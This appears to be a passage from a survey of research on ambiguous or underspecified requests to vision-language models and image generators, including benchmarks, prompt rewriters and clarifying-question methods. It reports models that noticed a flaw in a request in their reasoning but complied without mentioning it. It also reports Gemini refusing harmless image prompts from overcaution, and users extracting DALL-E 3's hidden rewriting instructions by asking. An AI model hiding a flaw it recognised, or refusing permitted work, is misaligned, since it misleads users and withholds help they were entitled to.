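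Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 44.7 on maths problems in conversation and 71.5 on the bullet list. The first stage, which taught it to wait, raised its conversation score to 55.6, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Adding the second stage, which taught it to answer well after a conversation, raised the score to 71.7. Across the five models, the method brought maths scores in conversation to 92–100% of those on the bullet list. Instructing the models to wait, without training, achieved little and sometimes made things worse.

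This is strong evidence that the models already had the ability, but weaker evidence that the training would help in ordinary use. The training conversations were constructed the same way as the test, and they always supplied the missing details eventually, whereas real users stop when they think they have said enough. After the first stage alone, the models tended to hold back too much, which someone with nothing to add will find as tiresome as a wrong guess.

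In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation instead of consulting all of it. The training used only school maths problems split into pieces, but the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. Even when both were given the entire conversation, these models beat models trained on full histories, which suggests that practice at keeping a summary had made them better at revising an answer as new facts came in.

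## Questions about a picture that do not say what is being asked

People who attach a photograph to a question can leave a lot out because they expect the picture to show what they mean. Someone who sends a photo of a ceiling and types "How do I remove this?" probably doesn't think the question is incomplete. A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and answers in text. The photo can make up for the missing words only if it shows the missing detail and the model connects that detail to the question.

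### What people ask on Korean forums

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Users Leave Unsaid* with questions that real people had asked. They collected 86,052 questions with pictures from nine Korean websites, including a large general question-and-answer site and forums for gamers, biologists and programmers. They used GPT-4o to screen out unsafe, subjective and time-sensitive questions, then dropped those that three older models could answer and those where seeing the picture hardly improved the answer. After human annotators checked the rest, 653 questions remained.

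Each question has a checklist of one to five points that a good answer must contain. A model wrote the checklists from answers on the forums, and annotators corrected them. A model judge gives full, half or no credit for each point. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 45 models, at 48.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 48.0%. The scores are low partly because the filtering removed the easy questions.

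The researchers also wrote an explicit version of every question. In the ceiling example, which is a real question, the person had taken down a hook and wanted to remove the part left behind. The explicit version describes that part as the metal fitting that remains after detaching a white ceiling hook. Another person asked whether there were more baby dragons "besides those 3", and the explicit version includes the names of the video game and the quest.

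GPT-5.1 wrote these versions with access to web search, and three annotators checked and corrected them. The model's instructions were to keep the original intent and scope, replace words like "this" with concrete descriptions, and use search only to identify names that the question or its answer strongly implied. Each version also had to be answerable without seeing the picture.

Rewriting alone raised the scores of six models by 7.8 to 21.7 points. The smallest, GPT-5 Nano, went from 21.2% to 43.0%. For two models, the researchers also tested whether web search could do the same job:

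| Model | Original question | Original, with search | Explicit question | Explicit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that search cannot compensate for what users leave unsaid, but search recovered about three-quarters or more of what rewriting the questions gained. They do identify a real obstacle, which is that "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for, so the model first has to work out from the picture what to look up. The comparison also favors rewriting, because the model that wrote the explicit questions could search the web and the annotators searched again to correct its mistakes. The "explicit question" column therefore already includes some of the benefit of searching.

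Part of the gain from rewriting also comes from a clearer statement of what the person wanted, and part comes from knowledge that the rewrite added. The dragon player presumably knew which game they were playing and didn't think to name it. But the screenshot showed the game, and a model that recognised it would not have needed the name. In such cases, the rewrite supplied what the model had failed to recognise in the image. This would explain why the smallest model gained most. The gains of 8 to 22 points are best read as an upper limit on what clearer wording alone would achieve.

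A pilot with 100 English questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange found smaller gains of 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 Nano gained the least of the four models tested, so the pattern of small models gaining the most may not hold outside the Korean set.

Even with explicit questions, GPT-5 missed more than 40% of the available credit. Some of the remaining errors came from a lack of local knowledge. For example, models suggested that orange bags beside a rural road were safety markers or wasp traps, whereas Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags put out for winter snow. Errors in which the model referred to the wrong part of the picture rose from 5.2% to 16.6% of all errors after the questions were rewritten. However, 87% of those answers had already been wrong before the rewriting and had been classified as other types of error. The rewritten questions named the object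 in question, which made it clear when the model was referring to something else.

### When the picture should settle the meaning

It is hard to tell how much of the answer to a forum question is determined by the picture. Several groups have therefore built tests in which the picture is supposed to show which of two or more specific readings is meant. For example, "The chicken is ready to eat" can describe a hungry bird or a cooked one, and a photograph normally shows which.

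*MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) pairs each ambiguous text with two pictures that call for different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the pictures and always picks the more common reading gets half the questions right but never both in a pair. Models got both right 53.2% of the time on average, compared with 89.0% for people. The top model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 78.9%. Models did best when a single word had two meanings and worst when the sentence had two possible structures. The 53.2% average may not have been updated, because the published version reports it for 25 models and an earlier version, with 261 texts, reports exactly the same figure for 24.

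Requests can be harder to interpret than ambiguous sentences because the words may not mention what the speaker wants. A person who looks into a messy room and says "this is a disaster!" probably wants someone to tidy it. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,677 images from film scenes and everyday first-person video. GPT-4o wrote a direct request for each image and then rewrote it as a sarcastic, humorous or idiomatic remark, and human raters chose and filtered the results. The remark must not reveal the action or the object, so even "turn it off" would be excluded because it reveals the action.

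The model has to pick the speaker's real intention from four options. In one item, the speaker wants someone to move a sedan out of a handicapped parking spot. Every item has one wrong option that takes the remark literally, one that fits a completely different scene, and one that makes sense except that it depends on an object missing from the picture (a fire hydrant, in the sedan item).

On a sample of 400 items, people scored 94% and the best model, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, scored 72.3%. Most models erred most often by choosing the literal option. They recognized what was in the picture but didn't use it to interpret the words.

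GPT-4o is a clearer example of a model not making full use of the evidence it has. On the film scenes, it scored 65.1% when it saw the picture, but 69.5% when it first wrote a short caption and then answered from the caption alone. A caption can't hold more information about the scene than the picture it came from, so the gain must come from better use of the same evidence. GPT-4o also scored 46.4% with no picture, well above the 25% expected from guessing, which means the remarks and answer options reveal more about the correct answer than they should.

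*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes 372 questions in which the text and the picture are both ambiguous and each has to resolve the other. In one, a man says "My wife and I met a couple on the boat" and asks which of the women in a photograph is his wife. The sentence could mean that they met on the boat or that the couple was aboard while he was elsewhere, and the photograph doesn't show which woman is his wife. Only the setting of the photograph, a riverbank or a cruise deck, combined with what the text reveals about the speaker's age, gives a single answer.

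The full collection has 1,278 questions in Chinese, English and Malay. GPT-4o answered 60.1% correctly in the easier of two versions, but got every question right in only 35.0% of the groups of related questions. On the doubly ambiguous questions, it answered 53.2% correctly and got every question right in 21.7% of the groups.

Some of the scores are doubtful measures of understanding. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the early version of MMA with 74.3% but scored only 26.4% on MUCAR, where answers had to follow a fixed template. A gap that large probably has more to do with the template than with ambiguity.

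The newest test adds a third channel. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAD*, wrote 327 questions that are supposed to need a text, a picture and a sound clip together. The questions come in 86 groups that share a scene, and within a group the researchers change one ingredient at a time so that the right answer changes too. The best of 14 models was Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | What counts | Best model | People |
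|---|---|---|---|
| VAGUE (2024) | Single items | 72.3% | 94.0% |
| TRIAD (October 2026) | Single questions | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| TRIAD | Whole groups | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| TRIAD, no answer options | Whole groups | 4.6% | 79.2% |

The best model almost matches people on single questions but trails them by much more on whole groups of questions. Kang and colleagues emphasise the group gap, which they take as a sign that models don't follow a scene consistently. But the model's group score of 71.2% is roughly what its single-question score of 90.4% predicts. Groups average 3.8 questions, so if its errors were scattered at random, it would pass about 68% of groups. The human result is the unusual one, because people's mistakes must have clustered in a few difficult groups.

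In the last row, where there were no options to choose from, Gemini answered 18.4% of single questions acceptably, while people managed 88.4%. The paper treats these scores as a lower bound because the judges count refusals and malformed replies as wrong, which makes the result somewhat less worrying. Still, a model that can choose the right reading from a list but seldom produces it unprompted would be of limited use, because users don't supply a list.

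Many items also seem to be answerable without all three ingredients. People who couldn't see the pictures still got 70.5% of the groups right, and Gemini got 42.6% from the text alone. If every item worked as designed, both figures should be far lower.

### Requests that the picture contradicts

A picture can also show that the user has made a mistake. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on about 650 requests that sound reasonable until one looks at the image. Some mention an object that isn't there. Others could refer to several things, as when a robot is told to turn off "the computer" and put it away, but there is more than one on the desk. A third group relies on a page that contradicts itself, such as a product listing with one lipstick brand in the title and another in the specifications. The rest would be impossible or dangerous to carry out in the scene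 shown.

OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw 31.5% of the time and GPT-4o 35.4%. When Yan and colleagues asked about the flaw directly, with questions like "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?", o3's score rose to 83.5% and GPT-4o's to 65.1%. They conclude that the models were mostly able to detect the flaws but didn't point them out unless prompted.

The direct questions are weaker evidence than they look, because every request in the set was flawed and so the right answer was the same for every item in a category. A model that tends to say "no" would appear excellent at noticing absent objects. GPT-4o scored 90.1% on questions about absent objects but 28.7% on those about contradictory pages, where the right answer was "yes".

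Stronger evidence comes from a run in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer mentioned it in only 17.7%. In the rest of those cases, the model recognized the flaw but complied with the request without mentioning it. For o3, the overall gap between reasoning and final answers was 14.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the contradictory pages. The smaller open models showed almost no gap because they rarely noticed the flaw.

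Telling o3 and GPT-4o to be cautious and to put correctness above compliance raised both models' scores by about 15 points, but slightly lowered their scores on requests with several possible referents. Allowing GPT-4o to ask a question instead of answering raised its score by 22.8 points. Requiring the models to ask a question raised o3's score above 94% and GPT-4o's above 96%.

Asking therefore helped most, but the scoring heavily favoured it. A question earned credit if it was relevant to the hidden flaw, even though nobody answered it and the model never had to finish the task. The set contained no sound requests, so a model that questioned everything was not penalised. The experiment shows that these models can identify what is wrong when they have to comment on it, but not whether they can tell when a comment is needed. Testing that requires a mix of sound and flawed requests, including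 flawed ones like those in *MMPCBench* (2026), where the wording stays ambiguous however carefully the model studies the image.

### Four replies to one question

The ceiling question allows at least four kinds of reply. Suppose that the photo shows a metal fitting in plasterboard, and that the person has typed only "How do I remove this?" (The replies are invented.)

The model could *guess* and answer, "Grip it with pliers and turn it anticlockwise." This is quick and may well be right, but if the fitting is an anchor that has opened out behind the board, pulling on it could tear a hole in the ceiling.

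It could *hedge* by answering, "If it has a thread, unscrew it. If it's an expanding anchor, push it through and fill the hole." The reply is longer, and the person has to work out which half applies. That takes little effort here because they have the fitting in front of them, but it would be tedious with six possible types.

The model could *correct the premise* by replying, "That part isn't meant to come out. Leave it in and fill over it." This is the most useful reply if the model has identified the anchor correctly, because the person was about to attempt the wrong job. If the model has misidentified it, the person will give up on a job that would have taken ten seconds.

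The model could also ask the user a question about the ceiling anchor in the photograph. "What type of anchor is it?" would be useless, since someone who knew that might not need help. "Does it turn when you twist it?" is much better, because anyone can reach up and check. "Do you want to hang something else there?" asks about the user's intent, which a photograph of the ceiling can't show.

The best reply depends on what the picture shows. If a thread is visible, the model can safely answer directly. If there are two different fittings, it has good reason to ask which one the person means, and if there is only a blank ceiling, it should correct the person. The best reply also depends on how serious a mistake would be and how disruptive a question would be, which some image generators explicitly compare before asking anything. When a spoken request is about a live scene, the model may also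 be able to wait for a better view.

Each test described above rewards only some of these replies. In the multiple-choice tests, a model can only commit to one reading. With a checklist, a hedged answer gets full marks if it includes the right method anywhere. Yan and colleagues reward corrections and questions but never a sensible guess. Tuning a model on one of these tests could easily make it worse at the others.

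### Training a model to ask

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* that models rarely ask clarifying questions because their training rewards answering. To build their test, ClearVQA, they took clear questions about pictures and had GPT-4 make them unclear. They knew what each "user" wanted because they had the original questions and answers. Some of the unclear versions could refer to several things in the picture, some leave out what the person wants to know, and some contain a misspelling that changes the meaning. Twelve volunteers selected the test questions that seemed realistic.

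In one example, a picture shows people standing near a food truck, with a pizza in the foreground. The question "What are they standing in front of?" could be about the type of vehicle or the type of business. A good clarifying question offers a specific interpretation ("Are you asking about the type of business?") that the user can confirm with one word.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model practised on sample conversations, in which it either asked a clarifying question or immediately answered a question that was already clear. The second used *direct preference optimisation*, a method that shows the model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred reply was a clarifying question if the user's question was unclear, and an answer otherwise. Without the clear questions, the model could learn to ask for clarification every time.

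During testing, GPT-4 played the user, compared the model's question with the true intent, and replied only "yes" or "no". If three attempts failed, the model had to answer without the clarification. The larger of the two trained models, with 13 billion parameters, scored 37.9 out of 100 when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer directly. LLaVA-1.5, the model it was built from, scored 31.9, so training did not improve direct answers, and the gain came from the exchange. When the researchers replaced the exchange with a caption of the image and a fixed "yes", the score was 33.3, so extra text about the picture accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

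When the trained model asked a clarifying question, the original question was unclear about 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. But it asked for clarification on only 54% of the unclear questions, compared with 44% for GPT-4o, and answered the rest as though nothing were missing. On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, it asked for clarification on 41% and gained 4.4 points.

These gains are modest and come from small, old models. The simulated user also inflates them because, as usual, it has a fixed intent to check each question against. The yes-or-no format would do little for someone who can't tell which of the offered interpretations is closest. Jian and colleagues add that their model seldom produced a truly new question after a "no".

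Another approach is to find the missing details without asking the user. In Chen, Fang and colleagues' *IntentLens* (2026), a user points a camera at a café dish and requests something with "this kind of vibe", but cheaper and better for a quick lunch nearby. The photograph can show the style of the food but not what this person considers cheap. The system therefore uses the picture, the user's past choices, and reviews and other data about the candidate restaurants. It then writes a fuller version of the request and ranks the candidates against it. In training, it receives a bonus for looking something up only if the evidence puts a suitable restaurant higher in the ranking than both the original request and the rewritten one would without that evidence.

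Chen and colleagues report that this outperforms systems that match the request to the candidates directly. The baseline scores look like fractions of 29 requests in one test set and 71 in the other, so small differences mean little. A user's history can replace an answer from the user when today's lunch resembles previous ones, but a user who has just been paid and is taking a friend out may not want the cheap sandwich their history suggests.

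## Short image prompts and the details a generator adds

An image generator usually has only the words of the prompt to work from, so it has to choose every detail they leave out. When someone asks a question about an existing photograph, the photograph supplies some of the missing details. A written story can mention an astronaut's flag patch without naming the country, but a picture of the patch has to show some flag.

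In *T2I-Copilot*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave image generators the prompt "An astronaut with a flag patch drifting in space". Google's Imagen 3 drew an American flag and Tencent's HunyuanDiT drew a Chinese one. Both pictures comply with the prompt. They also tried a sentence about a Mustang thundering across an open plain, where "Mustang" could mean a horse or a car. Most generators drew a car, but FLUX.1-dev drew a car and a horse together, which a user is unlikely to have meant.

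### Captions and defaults

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. Let *d* stand for all the details that a prompt leaves open, such as the flag, the lighting and the direction the astronaut faces. The chance that the model produces a particular image is then

P(image | prompt) = Σ P(image | prompt, d) × P(d | prompt)

where the sum runs over every possible *d*. The last factor describes the model's defaults. It reflects the pictures and captions in the training data, which may differ a good deal from what the people typing the prompt want.

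Captions from the web leave out much of what their pictures show. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al., 2023) lists the usual omissions: the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colors and sizes, and any visible writing. Some captions don't describe the picture at all, such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a photo of a bathtub. A model that is trained on many pictures of kitchens with sinks, but few captions that mention the sinks, learns to put sinks in kitchens without being asked, which users nearly always want.

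OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in the model's pictures tended to look White, female and young unless the prompt specified otherwise, and that repeating a vague prompt could produce very similar images. A detail stated about one person could also affect how another was depicted. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar, the violinist tended to look Asian too. Changing "Asian" to "African" did not have the same effect.

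### Why DALL-E 3 needed a rewriter

To make DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, follow detailed prompts more closely, OpenAI mainly improved the captions it was trained on. Betker and colleagues trained a model to write long captions describing a picture's subject, background, style, colors and visible text. They used it to recaption the whole training set, then tested different mixtures of synthetic and original captions. Pictures matched their text better when the mixture contained more synthetic captions, so they trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% originals.

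DALL-E 3 had learned from long descriptions, but people typed short ones, and generators do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Long captions probably also change what an omission means. If captions describe nearly everything in an image, leaving out the sink suggests that the kitchen doesn't have one, whereas the same omission reveals little if captions seldom mention sinks. The prompt "a kitchen" would then describe an oddly empty room to a model trained on long captions.

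OpenAI's solution was to have GPT-4 expand the prompt. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 followed hidden instructions to turn the user's request into a longer description, which DALL-E 3 then drew. The examples that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 freely added details that weren't in the original prompts. In one, "a man holding a sword" became a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a blade that glows blue. In another, a frog playing dominoes wore a jacket and jeans and played against an elderly raccoon.

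The researchers measured the effect on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, using a version of GPT-4 that can read images as the judge:

| Generator | Correct with the original prompt | Correct with the expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

Expansion helped DALL-E 3 more than twice as much as the other two models, as one would expect if training on long captions had made it depend on long prompts. The judge compared each picture with the original prompt but was told to ignore any objects the prompt didn't mention, so unwanted objects didn't lower the score. When human raters compared how well different generators followed prompts, they saw the expanded text instead of the original, so a picture could have received full marks even if the expansion had misread what the user wanted.

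OpenAI also used rewriting to enforce its rules. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded products in generic terms and added attributes to people the prompt didn't describe. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service could read the rewritten prompt but could not turn rewriting off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* includes an example in which "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes a prompt of more than 80 words, with a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier added. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026.

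### Instructions for a 2026 rewriter

Training captions are still much more detailed than the prompts people type. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a small, cheaply trained image generator for which GPT-4.1 captioned 800 million pictures, averaging about 109 words each. In a smaller trial, training on detailed captions alone worked better than training on brief ones or an even mixture. The team uses another model, GPT-5.5 by default, to rewrite prompts before they reach the generator, and describes this as standard practice in modern systems. GPT-5.5 also helped write its own rewriting instructions, revising them based on summaries of failed images.

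The team published those instructions in full. The rewriter is told to keep every object, attribute, action, relationship and setting the user described, and to make few or no changes to an already detailed prompt. It may add visual details to make the scene concrete, but not important new objects or anything that alters the meaning. If the user asks for four dogs, it should describe each dog separately. It should also spell out anything the prompt clearly implies, so "a blackboard showing the answer to 2+2" becomes one showing "2+2=4".

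Another rule is "Do not ask questions." The rewriter also must not offer alternatives or use words such as "maybe" and "or". These rules make sense because an image generator can't draw uncertainty, but they turn each guess into a flat statement that looks the same as the user's own words. Nothing in the prompt then marks which details the generator could safely change. A similar problem occurs when a chatbot treats its own early answer as settled.

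The worked examples in the instructions go further than the rules in adding detail. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a young woman with long dark hair and a beige trench coat, just after sunrise. "A family portrait" becomes a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son in a sunlit garden. Language models imitate examples as well as following rules, so a grandmother raising two boys who asks for "a family portrait" may get a picture of a family unlike hers.

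With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, Lens's score rose from 0.843 to 0.930 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. But the team wrote special instructions for this test, gave the rewriter the test's own list of what each picture had to contain, and told it to follow the list if the list and the prompt conflicted. An ordinary user's prompt comes with no such list, so the result shows how much rewriting can help when the rewriter is given the picture's requirements.

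On OneIG, a broader test, the score rose only from 0.532 to 0.557, also with special instructions. With the smallest rewriter, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, Lens did worse on three of the four tests than it did with no rewriter.

### Checking a rewrite against a picture

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, argue that prompt rewriters infer too much because they work only with text. A detail that reads well may be impossible to draw, or may contradict the request once drawn. In their example, a rewriter expands "a glass of water turned upside down" into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air.

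Their system, FaithRewriter, learns from pictures of such mistakes:

1. A language model expands a prompt, and an image generator draws the expanded version.
2. A model that reads images compares the picture with the original prompt. If it finds a clear error, it identifies the phrase responsible and writes a corrected version.
3. The generator draws the corrected version. The image-reading model then checks that the error has gone, that everything in the original prompt has survived and that nothing else has broken.

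In one case, the original prompt described a man at a barbecue leaning back slightly from a flare-up. The rewriter made him lean back "exaggeratedly" from large orange flames without specifying where they came from, and the generator drew a fireball bursting out of his spatula. The correction placed the flames on the grill but kept them large and orange, details the first rewrite had added.

Between 55% and 65% of the first rewrites led to a clear error, and 35–45% of all the prompts yielded a correction that passed every check. The researchers used these corrections to train small language models, first to imitate them and then, by direct preference optimisation, to prefer them to the flawed rewrites. Training the models to prefer the corrections to the users' short prompts instead would mostly have taught them that longer is better. The trained rewriter works from text alone, without generating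 an image.

To test it, the researchers asked ten multiple-choice questions about each picture. These are the percentages of correct answers with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

| Model used as rewriter | No rewriting | Untrained | Trained on text-only rewrites | FaithRewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 62.1 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.1 | 59.7 | 68.8 | 74.8 |

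Liu and colleagues write that every rewriting method beat the original prompt, but three of the scores in their results are lower than the original prompt's. Those scores support their main claim, since they show that rewriting from text alone can make results worse. A breakdown of the Hunyuan result also supports it. Having the rewriter criticize its own text added 0.2 points, while showing a model the picture added 1.8. Filtering the corrections and training on preferences added another 2.7.

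The gains were largest where prompts depended on the arrangement of objects. On a test of spatial prompts, the overall score rose from 63.1 to 70.8, and the score on questions about one object hiding another rose from 38.2 to 53.4. On GenEval, the score rose only from 0.87 to 0.89.

About 60 volunteers from the researchers' institution also ranked four pictures for each of 60 prompts by how faithfully they matched the prompt, with 1 the best. FaithRewriter's average rank was 1.41, an untrained rewriter's was 2.68 and the original prompt's was 3.55. The volunteers ranked the original prompt last even in the Llama comparison, where the automatic score had placed it above the untrained rewriter. Rewritten prompts may simply produce more attractive pictures, and raters find attractiveness hard to ignore even when told not to judge by looks alone.

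These experiments test whether a rewrite preserves the details stated in the prompt. The test prompts are machine-written and full of details, most of which real users leave out. One describes a photographer with one lens, a curator with three placards and a blurred reflection in a glass case, and the questions cover exactly those things.

Generating an image from the rewritten prompt can't reveal what the user left unstated. If the user asks for an astronaut with "a flag patch" and the rewriter makes the flag American, the image will match the request and the judge will find no fault, even if the user wanted a different one. The image is made from the prompt, so it adds no information about what the user wanted. FaithRewriter's corrections avoid unrelated additions, which should reduce the number of guesses, but the remaining guesses are no better informed.

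### Gemini's images of people

A developer's hidden choices can also override details the user supplied. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people, three weeks after adding image generation to the app. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to draw white people.

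Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He explains that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people, so Google tuned the feature to show a range. He adds that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

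Raghavan gives two causes. The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model gradually became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts it mistook for sensitive ones. He adds that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

The two faults affected different kinds of detail, one implied and the other stated. The historical setting of a prompt for a Viking already narrows the figure's ethnicity, but the system treated ethnicity as open because the prompt did not mention it. A prompt for "a white veterinarian" does mention it, and a refusal ignores that information. In both cases the system had the information but failed to use it, so a longer prompt would not necessarily have helped.

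Raghavan refers only to "tuning" and doesn't say whether Google changed the model through training, added hidden text to users' prompts, or did both. OpenAI's equivalent rule is better documented because it was part of ChatGPT's prompt rewriter. After a trial in which DALL-E 3 mostly drew young white women when it drew people, OpenAI adjusted the rewriter to describe a wider range of people when the user's prompt didn't specify.

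The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that users could get the instructions by asking for them. Different accounts received identical text, though OpenAI had not confirmed that it was genuine. The version The Decoder printed required the model rewriting the prompt to specify descent and gender for each person in "ALL images with people", while keeping its choices "grounded in reality". A model following that rule has to infer that a request for a Viking is a special case.

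OpenAI had already faced a milder form of Google's problem. In October 2023, it acknowledged that automatically rewriting prompts could change their meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with what users wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A second rewriting step raised the system's score against OpenAI's own standard for these changes from 64.0 to 77.1 in the best case, but OpenAI launched without it to keep the product fast and simple. The score doesn't measure whether users liked the results.

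### The most likely image, a varied set or a visible choice

The simplest policy is to draw whatever the user most probably wants. Suppose that 70% of people who ask for the astronaut want flag A, and 10% want each of flags B, C and D. Always drawing A satisfies 70% of them. Picking a flag at random in the same proportions satisfies only 52% (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). If the product shows one picture and the user cares about the detail, random variation makes them less likely to get what they want.

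Always filling in an unstated detail with the most popular choice requires knowing what users want, and a generator's defaults are poor evidence of that. If one generator defaults to the American flag and another to the Chinese flag, they can't both match the most popular choice among the same users. This policy also disappoints the same people every time, since those who want a less popular flag never get it.

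When the system shows four pictures, using flag A in all of them still satisfies 70% of users, picking each flag at random satisfies about 80%, and showing each flag once satisfies everyone. The system still has to choose which details to vary, because even three unspecified details with four options each make 64 combinations.

Many users won't mind how a generator fills in other details, such as a veterinarian's ethnicity. The case for varying these details rests on the combined effect of all the pictures. OpenAI was concerned that uniform defaults could reinforce stereotypes, and the scale has grown since then. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. However, OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its chosen mix might not match the population of any real place. The argument for variety also doesn't apply to Vikings, because asking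 for Vikings already narrows how the people should look.

Some newer generators produce less varied pictures than their predecessors. In the OneIG results that *Lens* reports, Seedream's diversity score fell from 0.277 in version 3.0 to 0.191 in version 4.0, while its score for matching the prompt rose from 0.818 to 0.892. FLUX.2-Klein also matches prompts better than FLUX.1 Dev but scores lower on diversity. The trade-off varies between models. Google's Nano Banana 2.0 matches prompts almost as well as Seedream 4.0 but has a higher diversity score, 0.245.

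A third option is to show users what the system has filled in. Chen and colleagues' system lists unclear elements before it draws anything, along with a question about each and the answer it will otherwise assume. For two cupcakes on a plate, it notes that the prompt doesn't specify the type of plate and assumes a simple white ceramic one. The user can correct this or let it stand. (Other systems question the user only when they judge the answer to be worth the interruption.)

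The user can also set how much the system may invent. On the lowest setting, it keeps strictly to the user's words. But the picture still needs a plate, so the image generator chooses one, and the user can't read that decision. Showing every assumption can make the list tedious to review, since it can also cover lighting, focus and emotional impact, and few people want to approve details as minor as a plate. A shorter list of only the details that are both uncertain and likely to matter would include the astronaut's flag and omit the plate.

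According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a general model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt before the image tool uses it. Developers can read the revised prompt in the tool's response, but users of their apps see it only if the developer displays it.

OpenAI also encourages users to leave less to the rewriter. Its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises them to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints, and to say what must stay the same when they edit a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Sketch, a feature that lets people draw their idea. For the astronaut's patch, a rough drawing of the right flag could be enough.

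## Image generators that ask before they draw

An image generator could ask which flag an astronaut should wear instead of guessing. But a short prompt leaves hundreds of details open and users will answer only a few questions, so the system has to work out which questions are worth asking.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to turn the prompt into a graph of the objects the picture might contain. Each object and attribute has an importance score and a probability for each possibility. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that the picture includes a fork. The user can edit the graph or answer the agent's questions.

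The researchers compared three ways of choosing the questions. One multiplied importance by uncertainty and asked about whatever scored highest. Another showed the graph to a language model and had it write a question. The simplest gave the model only the conversation so far and some principles for good questions, and it scored best on almost every measure. On DesignBench, the researchers' own set of 30 target images, its pictures scored 0.692 for similarity to the target, compared with 0.594 for the first method and 0.544 for drawing immediately.

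The simulated user may have favored the simplest method, which tended to ask questions like "What else is present in the image?" It could answer these easily because it had a full description of the target image, but a real person who knew what else should be in the picture might have said so already.

### Pictures as answers

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, went back to choosing questions by formula, but let users answer by clicking on pictures. Their system, APE, records the user's intent as a list of visual features and their values, such as "lighting: golden hour". In their example, Sarah wants an icon for her hiking club and types "an app icon for hiking". APE then works as follows:

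1. A language model reads the list so far and proposes features that are still open, with up to five options for each. It might suggest gaze direction for a portrait but not for a landscape.
2. The model imagines several complete intents that fit the list. If they disagree about a feature, APE treats that feature as uncertain.
3. APE scores the possible questions and picks the best, which for Sarah is what the main visual element should be.
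4. The image generator draws a picture for each option, such as a mountain, a backpack, boots or a trail. It uses the same random seed and settings each time, so that the pictures differ mainly in that feature.
5. Sarah clicks on the mountain, and APE adds it to the list. She could also choose "Other" and type an answer, or edit the list herself.

When she asks for the finished icon, a language model writes guidelines for prompting that generator, then follows them to turn the list into a prompt. This suits people who know what they want but lack the words for it, since recognizing the right lighting is easier than describing it.

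### Which question to ask, and whether to ask it

The standard measure of how informative a question is likely to be is its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy of the intent:

EIG(q) = H(intent) − Σ P(a) H(intent | a)

The sum runs over the possible answers *a* to the question *q*. The same quantity measured how much Taylor's friend revealed by sounding playful, but here the channel is a question. If the intent determines the answer and the user answers truthfully, the gain is the entropy of the answer. APE multiplies that entropy by a weight for how much the feature affects the match between the picture and the intent.

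Information is only worth having if it leads to a better picture. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory that compares the best the system can expect to do with the answer and without it:

value(q) = Σ P(a) × (best expected result after answer a) − (best expected result now)

The system should ask a question only when the expected loss avoided by asking is greater than the trouble to the user of answering.

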